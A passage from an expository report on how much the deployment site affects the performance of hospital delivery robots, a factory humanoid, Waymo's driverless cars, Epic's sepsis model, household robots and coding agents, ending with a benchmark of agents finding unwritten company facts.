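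Repeating the audit helped less than it would have if Sonnet's misses had been random. Three audits together found 64% of the statements instead of about 87%, and nine audits by the three models all missed the same 12 statements. The models were best at finding statements that contradicted another current file. They found two out of five when only the repository's history showed that a statement was out of date. They also did well on 20 errors that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi planted for the test. They caught every wrong schedule but missed two thirds of the wrong descriptions of what a program did.

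The real figures may be somewhat too high, because an earlier AI audit had already found 22 of the 47 statements. They also come from a single small repository, and an office with forty years of documents would be harder to audit. Stronger models and better instructions should raise the scores, though.

Automatic checks are more reliable for facts that a program can verify. A script can confirm that every folder named in a file exists, or that a stated total matches the number of items, and block any change that would make either untrue. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites ContextCov, a system that turns written instructions into such checks and raised agents' compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. Agents can write these checks with little effort, so a well-run project should be able to prevent the errors that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied.

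Checking the code against the documents would not find a fact that is absent from both, which is Naur's old point about knowledge that stays with a program's builders. An agent that documented the wholesaler's invoicing program would only repeat the manual's definition of status 40. It could do better by recording the corrections staff give it, which put unwritten facts into words. Those notes would need owners and dates, or they would accumulate like the rules in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository.

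## Robots and driverless cars observed at work

A supervisor may give an old code a new meaning without writing it down, but anyone who spent a week in the warehouse would probably hear about it. Researchers have made this kind of observation in hospitals, following delivery robots along the corridors and noting who loads them, what blocks them and what staff do when the robots stop. For factory robots and driverless cars, much of the published evidence comes from companies, regulators and reporters.

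### One robot on two kinds of ward

*Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) is an ethnographic study, based on workplace observation and interviews, of a hospital that used a self-driving delivery robot. Staff on the post-partum units, which care for mothers who have just given birth, made the robot part of their routine, but on the medical units it disrupted work and staff resisted it.

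Staff on the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions and thought the robot took more effort than it saved. Heavy traffic and clutter in their corridors also caused breakdowns. *A robot as a co-worker?* (Boinot, 2010), a short summary of the research, adds that the wards differed in who loaded the robot. It ran at fixed hours, and someone had to put linen in its tray. On the cancer ward, staff often had to break off to take a patient to the operating room, and if nobody was there when the robot came, the job didn't get done. On the post-natal ward, a maintenance worker who had no patients to move was always there to load it.

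The robot also announced its arrivals aloud and could not detect whether anyone was free to listen. According to a press account reproduced in *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, one member of the cancer ward's nursing staff swore at it for interrupting a phone call, and some staff kicked it. A worker on the post-natal ward called the same robot "my buddy".

The supplier could have learned about the loading problem by asking each ward who would be free at the scheduled times, but no floor plan would have shown it. We can't tell from the study which difference mattered most, because the medical units had the interruptions, the clutter and the missing loader all at once. The robot's maker, Aethon, used the findings to improve its design, according to *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

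### Painted lanes in a Danish basement

In 2016 a medium-sized Danish hospital installed mobile robots to spare its kitchen staff the physically demanding job of pulling heavy carts of cutlery through the basement. For *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (2021), Tornbjerg and Kanstrup interviewed 26 employees there in 2020, including 16 kitchen staff, and watched two of the robots at work.

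The corridors were narrow and had two marked lanes, one for pedestrians and cyclists and one for the porters' trucks. Nobody had formally decided which lane the robots belonged in. The hospital and the developers marked special robot lanes at the junctions, and staff expected the robots to keep to them. But the robots steered around people, trucks and abandoned boxes, often driving down the middle of the corridor, and stopped whenever something came too close. A robot that could not get past a box waited until the box was gone, and its battery could run down in the meantime.

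A hospital bought robots to help its kitchen staff, but the staff ended up looking after the robots. Eight of the 16 kitchen workers did the robots' jobs themselves because they felt they couldn't rely on the machines. The porters, who gained nothing from the robots and got stuck behind them, sometimes switched them off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. A tablet showed the kitchen staff where each robot was but not what it was doing, so they couldn't tell a technical fault from sabotage.

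The hospital had not run a pilot, and Tornbjerg and Kanstrup think one might have revealed these problems in time to fix them. A pilot would probably have shown the stoppages within days, though the porters' hostility may have taken longer to build up. *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work* (Tornbjerg Eriksen, 2023), a doctoral thesis based on fieldwork at three Danish hospitals, also found that robots could increase the staff's workload. It recommends that hospitals decide who is responsible for the robots and employ people to support them.

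### Three years at ChristianaCare

ChristianaCare, a hospital group in Delaware, did employ such people. From April 2022 to August 2025 it tested delivery robots at a nine-floor hospital with more than 2,000 doors and 43 lift bays. It started with two robots, later added a third, and extended the service to more than 80 inpatient units. It wanted to relieve nurses of errands so that they could spend more time with patients.

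ChristianaCare's own account of the trial, *Charting Nurse-led Innovation*, reports more than 48,600 deliveries, about 40 a day, or one every two days for each unit. Pickup and drop-off took 38 minutes on average.

The robots needed a lot of help. ChristianaCare began with one full-time assistant per robot, who used a remote control to get it through lifts and manual doors or past blockages. By 2024, one assistant looked after all three robots during the day. A new link to the lift controls let the robots ride alone, but only between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m., when the lifts were less busy. Some automatic doors closed before a robot could get through, so staff walked the entire campus to find these doors, then altered badge readers and door timers. The ordering screen listed more than 80 destinations, some under labels that nurses didn't use, so items went to the wrong place or sat until someone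 claimed them.

The trial also revealed that nurses had a way of getting supplies that appeared in no official procedure. When a unit ran short of something, a nurse would walk to a neighbouring unit and borrow it, which took about three minutes. Using a robot might take 15 minutes, because the nurse had to call a colleague on the other unit, who had to stop work, summon the robot, wait for it, load it and send it off. ChristianaCare calls the borrowing a "cup of sugar" practice. This hidden fact determined whether the robots would be useful for these errands, yet managers learned of it only when nurses resisted using them. The group then began to set up central stock rooms that the robots could reach.

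Some features worked technically but failed in practice. When a doctor ordered a pain-relief pump, the electronic record system could send a robot with the pump before a nurse had opened the patient's chart. Nurses thought the robots were too slow for urgent equipment and preferred to fetch it themselves. A button beside 12 of the beds summoned a robot loaded with supplies, but nurses seldom pressed it. The robots did better with errands that could wait, such as moving medical records at night. Pharmacy technicians benefited most because they no longer had to leave their work to carry medicines that couldn't go through the hospital's tube system.

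ChristianaCare had planned for six robots but kept two, mainly for discharge medicines and equipment, and nurses are no longer the priority users. The group had publicised the project widely, so its admission that the robots helped other staff more than nurses is credible. But it had not measured beforehand how long nurses spent on errands, so nobody can say how much of their time the robots saved.

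*When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) uses a computer simulation to show how easily the staff time saved by a delivery robot can disappear. The simulation replays 33,079 transport requests recorded at a German university hospital, with two robots available. A robot saves a porter the walk between two departments, but one person has to meet it at each end. Staff also spend about two extra minutes getting it under way, and another two cleaning it if it carried a specimen or instruments. With medicines or supplies, the robot saves staff time only if the walk would have taken more than about two minutes, which is some 140 metres at the simulated walking speed. With specimens or instruments, the walk must be about twice as long. The time the second person takes to reach the robot increases both minimum distances.

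In the simulation, average delivery lateness was lowest when people carried everything. One dispatch rule used a forecast of how much help each robot trip would need, but 46% of the trips it approved began when no porter was free. Allowing trips only when a porter was free halved the calls for help and reduced lateness, mostly by using the robots less. The handling times are assumptions. The simulated porters also spent only about a fifth of their time on deliveries, so a hospital short of porters might gain more. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) concludes from a review of real trials that one hospital's results do not carry over directly to another unless their work and staffing are comparable.

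### A humanoid robot in a car factory

BMW Group reports a much smoother start at its factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it tried out a humanoid robot, Figure 02 from the company Figure AI. Over ten months in 2025, the robot picked up sheet metal parts and positioned them for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. It contributed to more than 30,000 cars, handling about three parts for each.

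BMW says the move from the laboratory to the production line went faster than expected, and that motions the robot had learned in the laboratory soon worked in regular shifts. This is evidence against the view that new machines always struggle at real sites. But BMW is reporting on its own pilot, and its announcement gives no figures for dropped parts, stoppages or human help. It also describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, which would come to roughly 2,100 hours over ten months, well above the reported 1,250. The robot may have begun full shifts partway through the pilot, or the 1,250 hours may exclude time spent waiting.

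BMW also chose the location carefully, picking the body shop because it was already highly automated and its staff had long experience with new technology. Other robots already brought nearly all the material to the line. BMW connected Figure 02 through standardised interfaces and involved its IT, safety, production and logistics departments early. Before a pilot, a robot must pass a theoretical assessment, a laboratory test on real BMW tasks and a short trial in a plant. By the time the pilot starts, the robot has practised the work and BMW has presumably dropped weaker candidates.

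Figure 02 did much the same job 90,000 times. This is good evidence that the robot can do that job, but little evidence of how it would handle conditions it had not practised for.

BMW's later projects involve more varied work. The company tested a different humanoid, Hexagon's AEON, at its Leipzig plant in December 2025. It planned another test in April 2026 and a pilot from that summer, in battery assembly and component manufacturing. eWeek's *BMW's Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) reports that Figure AI's newer robot, Figure 03, was to start work at Spartanburg on sequencing, which means arranging parts in the order the line needs them. Both projects change the robot and the task at once, so neither alone can show how much the site matters.

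### Suiting the site to the machine

BMW dealt with unfamiliar conditions by starting where they were rare. ChristianaCare altered its site, with new door timers, lift controls and stock rooms. Both approaches are sensible, and either may be cheaper than building a robot that can cope with anything.

Altering a site helps only with problems that somebody has noticed, and only if the machine responds to the alterations. The lanes in the Danish basement showed people where to expect the robots, but did not keep the robots there. A prepared site also needs upkeep. At ChristianaCare, hardware updates brought smaller drawers and new battery routines, which disrupted deliveries that had been running well.

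Choosing a convenient site makes the results harder to generalise. Suppose a company has one tidy hall and nine cluttered ones, and a robot succeeds at 99% of its tasks in the tidy hall and 60% in each of the others. If the company runs its pilot in the tidy hall, it will report 99%, although the average across all ten is about 64%. A company that first tries its AI agents on its best-documented software will get a similarly inflated success rate.

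### Waymo on the freeway

Driverless cars run on roads that their makers cannot rebuild, but a company can choose which roads its cars use. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. A year later, it allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

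Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 in connection with a recall over how its cars detected construction zones. In June, Waymo filed a recall report with the federal government that described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. It took corrective measures and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back the traffic behind them, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

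On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to serve ordinary streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. The company said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

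Waymo's overall safety record is nevertheless very good. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's own figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, also found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers. It compared 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four cities, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The Waymo figure is based on only 64 crashes,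 so chance could have moved it by about a quarter in either direction, which is far too little to explain the gap.

The overall figure averages over large differences between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. The study ends before Waymo offered freeway rides in California, so it provides very little evidence about freeway closures.

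#### Safe on average, unsafe at a closure

A driverless car can have a low average crash rate and still be dangerous in places it rarely encounters, because the average weights each condition by how often it occurs. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles. At the rates in the insurance study, it would have 128 crashes, while human drivers would have 406. Now suppose one mile in 10,000 passes a freeway closure, and the fleet crashes there at 100 times the normal human rate. Those 10,000 miles would add about four crashes, raising the total to 132 and reducing the fleet's advantage over human drivers by only one percentage point.

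The effect on Waymo's crash statistics was even smaller, because a car that enters a closed work zone and hits nobody adds no crash, even if it comes close to the workers. A regulator that waited for the crash rate to rise would learn about the problem only after people had been hurt.

Cars that run the same software are also likely to repeat one another's mistakes. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly. Three Waymo cars entered the same closure on the same day, which suggests that they shared an error. If so, adding cars would produce more incidents of the same kind until somebody corrected the software.

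Waymo's cars kept entering freeway closures even after the company had tried to correct the fault, although closures are easy to recognise as unusual because they normally have cones, signs and flashing lights. The correction may have made the errors less frequent without eliminating them.

It is harder to say whether the cars were worse than people at closures. That would take a count of the closures the cars handled correctly and a comparable rate for people, because a dozen wrong entries would be alarming in 200 closures but might be better than human drivers manage in 200,000.

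The ban can be defended without that comparison, since the department only had to judge whether a known fault was still putting people at risk. The incidents do not prove that Waymo's cars are less safe overall. If the ban moves passengers into cars that people drive, and Waymo's safety advantage extends to freeways, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT who spoke to Sataua, doubts that the existing record can settle such questions, because Waymo's cars and software keep changing. He also points out that remote staff help the cars when they run into difficulty, so those staff may deserve some of the credit for the good record.

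### What a short visit can miss

Observers are good at discovering how robot installations go wrong. They found that robots needed somebody to load or receive them, and that crowded corridors caused trouble, in an American hospital before 2008, in Denmark in 2020 and at ChristianaCare in 2022. The robots came from different makers, so a hospital that buys one now should expect both problems in some form.

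Brief observation can reveal problems without establishing how often they occur. Nurses at ChristianaCare observed 89 robot deliveries over 33 hours in late 2022 and saw the robots have trouble at lifts and staff disagree about who should unload them. But a fault that affects one delivery in 100 has about a 41% chance of never appearing in 89 deliveries. Over the whole trial, the same fault would have occurred nearly 500 times. Observers can also miss an error that looks like a success, such as a drawer emptied on the wrong unit.

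Publicity also skews the evidence. BMW had good reason to announce a pilot that went well, and California announced its ban because cars had failed. Even the careful comparison by Mutlu and Forlizzi covers only two kinds of ward in one hospital. Measuring the effect of a missing loader by itself would require running the same robot on dozens of wards and counting both successful and failed deliveries.

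## One system measured at many sites

Running one delivery robot on dozens of wards would be expensive, but software is cheap to copy. Hundreds of American hospitals have used the same program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When only the place changes, researchers can estimate the between-site variance, the part of the variation in results that comes from where people use the system. They have now come fairly close to this for hospital software, household robots and coding agents.

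This variance matters to buyers because two very different products can have the same average. Suppose one tool gets 80% of its tasks right at every site, while another gets 95% right at half of its sites and 65% at the rest. Both average 80%, but a company that buys the second tool can't tell from the average whether it will get 95% or 65%.

### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Epic Systems sells medical records software to many American hospitals, and in 2018 it released a model that predicts sepsis. Every 15 minutes the model uses a patient's record to calculate a risk score between 0 and 100. The hospital sets the minimum score that triggers an alert.

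*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared these scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

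With the alert set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was correct. Alerts are most useful for patients whom doctors have not treated with antibiotics in time, and the model caught just 183 such patients.

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how sepsis was defined rather than from the hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and ignored scores from after a doctor had acted. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition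 was of little clinical use. Because both the hospital and the definition changed, this study can't show how much each contributed to the gap.

A comparison of the Epic sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network comes closer to varying only the place. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists AUCs from 0.54, hardly better than guessing, to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to recognise in people who are already very sick. Sepsis occurred in about 12% of admissions at the two hospitals with the lowest AUCs and in 4% to 5% at the two with the highest.

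A hospital can look up its own sepsis rate, but the rate doesn't fully explain the differences in AUC between hospitals. One hospital with sepsis in 6.5% of admissions had an AUC of 0.60, while another with 8.2% had 0.70.

Patel and colleagues combined the nine results with two from Michigan and got an average of 0.65, with an I² of 99.7%. I² is the share of the variation among results that chance cannot explain. With samples this large, I² is close to 100% even when the differences are fairly small, so the range from 0.54 to 0.72 is more informative.

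### A better model, tuned to each hospital

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which uses a different algorithm and lets each hospital tune the model to its own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, using the same clinical definition of sepsis throughout.

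| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of the cases studied | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began too early for a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's new version beat the old one at every site, but the sites remained about as unequal as before. One minus the AUC is the chance that the model ranks a pair of patients in the wrong order. With the old version, that chance was 16% at the best site and 35% at the worst. The new version roughly halved these figures, to 8% and 18%, so the worst site's error rate was still more than twice the best site's.

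A hospital also can't simply copy another's settings. Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have had many more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14.

The bottom row of the table depends on both the model and how each hospital works. The model needs a blood count result to give a reliable score in the first hour, and hospitals differ in how quickly they get one. Wong, Currey and colleagues left out cases that began in that hour without a result. If we count those cases as missed, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

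All four health systems had tuned the model before using it, so the study can't show how much the tuning helped. Epic also changed the algorithm and the definition of sepsis between versions, and any of these changes could account for the improvement.

The definition of sepsis can affect a model's measured performance more than the type of hospital does. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the second version on about 250,000 visits to the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, and tested it on 198,494 later visits. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. Under the definition used in training, it was between 0.88 and 0.90 at large academic hospitals, community hospitals and very small hospitals. Training on all three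 types may have evened out the results. But the study grouped nine hospitals into these types, which can average out differences between individual hospitals.

A hospital choosing a model wants to know how well it will work there, which is much less certain than how well such models work on average. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026), a review of many different AI models, gives an average AUC of 0.913, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result for a new group of patients should fall, is 0.660 to 0.983. More studies would narrow the confidence interval, but results would still vary from one hospital to the next. Some of the prediction interval's width comes from differences between the models, so it overstates how much results vary because of the site alone.

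### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A household robot arrives in a new home without the years of records that a hospital can use to tune a model, so its makers have to hope that training in enough other homes will prepare it. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, tested whether it would in April 2025 with a model called π0.5.

The model described in *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) receives camera images and a request, such as putting the dishes in the sink. It works out the next step in words, such as picking up a plate, and then controls the robot's two arms and wheeled base. Its training data included about 400 hours of such robots working in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot, laboratory tasks and captioned pictures from the web.

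The company then took robots to three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots consistently put dishes in sinks, clothes in laundry baskets and loose items in drawers. The scores included partial credit, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50%. We can't tell from a high average how often the robots finished the job.

Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations to find out how much the variety of homes mattered. They used the same number of different examples for every version, so only the variety of locations changed. They then tested the versions on four tasks, including making a bed, in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. The average score generally rose with the number of locations. The robots also got better at picking up the object a person named, though they improved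 more slowly with kinds of object absent from training.

The most informative comparison is with a control version that the researchers trained on data from the test rooms themselves. The version trained on 104 other locations did about as well. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the room was no longer causing many of the errors, although four tasks are too few to rule out a modest advantage from training in the room, or a larger one on harder jobs. Both versions did significantly worse without the data from other robots and the web, so training on a variety of homes was not enough by itself.

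π0.5 still made mistakes. Unfamiliar drawer handles defeated it in some homes, and some cabinets were physically hard for it to open. It sometimes lost sight of a spill behind its own arm, or opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. Training in more homes should help with the handles, but an arm can hide a spill in any kitchen.

These tasks have nearly the same right answer in every home. For example, dirty dishes go in the sink almost everywhere. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a robot would handle facts specific to one household. A robot could train in 10,000 other kitchens and still not know that a particular family washes its good knives by hand and never leaves them in the sink.

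#### The power law and a later test

In 2024 researchers had already reported a regular pattern in *Data scaling laws in imitation learning for robotic manipulation*. They found that a robot's performance in new surroundings roughly followed a power law in the number of environments and objects in its training. If m is the number of environments, this means

error ≈ constant × m^(−b),

so every doubling of m reduces the error by the same proportion. The formula has the same form as the one for the share of surprises that a site has yet to meet, and improvement can be just as slow.

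Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPocket*, found the same pattern with 1,600 demonstrations of arranging a computer mouse, spread over 64 combinations of environment and object. The correlations with a power law were −0.96 and −0.88 in two tests. Correlations that strong mean the points lie close to the curve, but they don't measure its steepness. The data also cover only one simple task, and 64 combinations are too few to show whether the curve continues to 6,400 combinations.

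The second experiment tested where extra training helps most. Robots learned block sorting from 100 demonstrations, 25 in each of four rooms. People then viewed the robot's planned movements on a phone, overlaid on the real scene, and recorded a correction where the plan looked wrong. The table gives the robots' scores, out of a maximum of 1.

| Corrections | Score in room 4 | Score in the other rooms |
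|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 12 in room 4 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 48 in room 4 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 12 in each of the four rooms | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Twelve corrections in room 4 raised its score by 0.29, and another 36 there added only 0.05. When people made those 36 corrections in the other rooms instead, room 4 did not improve further, but the average score elsewhere rose from 0.76 to 0.93. The first few corrections in room 4 were therefore very effective, and later ones were more useful in other rooms. However, the original training included data from all four rooms, so the experiment doesn't show how many corrections a new room would need.

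Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* that general-purpose robot models still usually need some adaptation before they work well enough in practice. They had such models practise many tasks at once and learn from the results. With a suitable training method, the models also improved on tasks they had not practised, and this improvement grew with the number and variety of practice tasks.

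### Coding agents in 392 repositories

A coding agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed code change that a project's maintainers can merge into the program or close. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) asked how much a pull request's outcome depends on the repository that receives it. The data cover five agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025.

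The main outcome is the time until somebody, or an automatic rule, merges or closes the request. Some waits last seconds and others weeks, so Russo works with logarithms. In the multilevel model, the logarithm of each wait is the sum of

- an overall average,
- the effects of known features, such as the size of the change and the agent that wrote it,
- an offset for the repository, with variance τ² across repositories,
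- a remainder for the individual pull request, with variance σ².

The intraclass correlation (ICC), τ²/(τ² + σ²), is the share of the remaining variation that lies between repositories after the model accounts for the known features.

To see what the share means, suppose two repositories, A and B, receive three pull requests each. Measured in doublings of an hour, waits of 1, 2 and 4 hours become 0, 1 and 2. The figures in the table are calculated as if these six requests were the only ones.

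| | Waits in A (hours) | Waits in B (hours) | Variance between | Variance within | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent maintainers | 1, 2, 4 | 16, 32, 64 | 4 | 0.67 | 86% |
| Erratic maintainers | ¼, 2, 16 | 4, 32, 256 | 4 | 6 | 40% |

The typical wait is 2 hours in repository A and 32 in repository B, whether the maintainers are consistent or erratic. If they are consistent, you can predict a request's wait almost entirely from its repository. Knowing the repository still helps a good deal when they are erratic, but a request to B may well get an answer before one to A.

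Real pull requests from agents resemble the erratic case. In 392 repositories, Russo found an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 50%, which fell to 39% after adjustment for known features (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%). The size and age of the code explained almost none of the differences between repositories. Removing one unusual repository lowers the estimate to 31%.

With an ICC of 39%, a thousand pull requests from one repository estimate the average across repositories no better than two or three from different repositories (1/0.39 is about 2.6), because adding requests from the same repository doesn't remove its difference from that average. A company that tests an agent for months on one codebase therefore learns very little about how the agent will perform on the next.

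#### Agents compared with people

Repositories also differ in how they treat people's work, so Russo compared 10,623 pull requests from agents with 36,102 from people in the same 280 repositories. The between-repository variance in waiting time was 1.76 times as large for agents (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.18). When waits run to several hours, agents typically wait about 2.8 times as long in a repository one standard deviation slower than average as in an average one, and people wait about 2.2 times as long. Repositories also differed more in how often they rejected agents' requests than in how often they rejected people's. That variance ratio was 2.39, but it is on a different scale and not directly comparable with the ratio for waiting time. Russo did not detect any such difference for the number of comments or rounds of review.

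None of this measures whether the code was correct. Waiting time and rejection depend partly on how available and strict the maintainers are. More than half of the agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes, which leaves little time for anyone to read them. Agents' work was also about three times as likely as people's to be merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment (9.6% against 2.9%). A developer who starts an agent and accepts whatever it produces will have very short waits even if the code is bad. Benchmarks built from private code come closer to measuring correctness, because they check whether a change works.

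Some of the difference between agents and people may arise before a maintainer sees the code. In these 280 repositories, the ICC for waiting time was 0.30 for agents and 0.17 for people, a gap of 0.13. The gap was 0.10 for the size of the change, which the author sets before any review. People may give agents different work in different projects. Most repositories in the larger sample also received requests from only one of the five agents, so a difference between repositories may partly be a difference between agents.

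Unwritten rules are another possible cause. Just over half of the repositories had an instruction file for agents, but only 7 of 316 had a written policy on whether and how they accepted agents' contributions. Maintainers in the rest may have had firm views that they never wrote down. This would fit the results, but Russo could not test it. The agents in the data are also well over a year old. Newer ones write better code, which may be rejected less often but won't make a maintainer look at the request any sooner.

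### When more training sites help

We can't rank the three kinds of system by how much the site matters, because AUCs, kitchen-tidying scores and waiting times have no common scale. But the results suggest when a developer should train on more sites and when each site has to make its own adjustments.

More training sites help when the right action depends in the same way everywhere on things the system can observe. For example, a robot that has used 500 kinds of drawer handle will probably manage the next one without anyone in the house explaining it. Local adjustment is necessary when the same evidence calls for different actions in different places. An order with status 40 is on a customs hold at the invented wholesaler, but an order with the same status at another company may be waiting for a fax.

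Developers can test whether local knowledge helps by training one version of a system on many other sites and a second version on those sites plus the one in question. If the two do equally well, local knowledge adds little. Of the studies here, only Black and colleagues made this kind of comparison, and they found little difference for simple household tasks. Testing the sepsis model this way would require running the tuned and untuned versions side by side at the same hospitals. For coding agents, Russo suggests a trial period in the repository where the agent will work. The hypothesis, which nobody has yet tested, is that how long the agent's pull requests wait during those weeks, compared with people's, would predict later problems such as abandoned or reversed changes better than a benchmark score does.

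Some differences between sites are an intermediate case because they leave a visible sign. A model trained on data from hundreds of hospitals might learn to adjust its scores where sepsis is common. It would need many hospitals for this, however many patients each one has. The nine-hospital comparison covered more than 800,000 admissions, but it provides only nine examples for learning how hospitals differ.

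Local adjustment can also fail if the local records are wrong about what matters. Epic built its first sepsis model on billing codes and on the times when doctors acted, so the model learned partly to predict what doctors already suspected. An agent tuned on the wholesaler's manual would fail the same way, though it might learn what status 40 means from records of what eventually happened to those orders. In the block-sorting rooms, anyone holding the phone could see that a planned movement was wrong, so the corrections didn't depend on old records.

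## Tests of whether agents find facts nobody wrote down

Russo could not check whether unwritten rules caused agents' trouble in certain repositories, because nobody had a list of the rules. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a company and planting a fact in it. They then know what an agent should find and can count how often it does.

Gruenbaum and colleagues tested this with Era by Eon, software that generates a fictional company and imitations of its business systems. The company in their test has 250 business customers, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded sales calls. The correct answer depends on a hidden fact that agents can't learn from the question, the company's documents or the records the question asks about. Other company data always contains evidence of that fact.

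### A promise on a recorded call

In one question, the agent has to work out what service credit (a discount for poor service) a customer named Dovewood Analytics is "actually owed" on its current contract. It has to give the percentage, the first month the credit applies and the number of months it covers. The contract ran from 19 September 2023 to 19 September 2024, and its credit field in the sales system contains a 0. An agent that checks only that field will answer that the company owes Dovewood nothing.

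Dovewood has 23 recorded calls. At the end of one, on 22 August 2024, a salesperson promises a credit and admits that "it is not in the contract paperwork yet". The credit is five percentage points off for each calendar month of the contract in which Dovewood had to open an urgent support ticket. It is capped at 15 points and runs from the first such month.

The agent then has to apply this rule to the support records. Dovewood opened eleven tickets, and the four urgent ones were dated 6 December 2023 and 1 March, 31 May and 18 September 2024. Four months at five points each make 20, which the cap reduces to 15. December 2023 to September 2024 is ten months, counting the first and last. The right answer is therefore 15% from December 2023 for 10 months, and the agent has to get all three values right.

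Before a question goes to an agent, the benchmark's code checks that it meets four conditions:

- The agent can reach the evidence, which in this case is the call, the tickets and the contract.
- The data allow only one answer. If Dovewood had two contracts, for instance, the question would be ambiguous.
- The obvious record gives a wrong answer, as the 0 does.
- The answer consists of two or three exact values, so a program can mark it.

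### Stated rules and hidden facts

Gruenbaum and colleagues wrote eight questions of this kind and gave each agent three attempts at each. They tested six models in two agent programs, only one of which let the model write and run code. For comparison, they gave each agent one attempt at each of 27 questions where the question or a company document stated every rule.

| Model | Stated rules, with code (of 27) | Hidden facts, with code (of 24) | Hidden facts, without code (of 24) |
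|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 12 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

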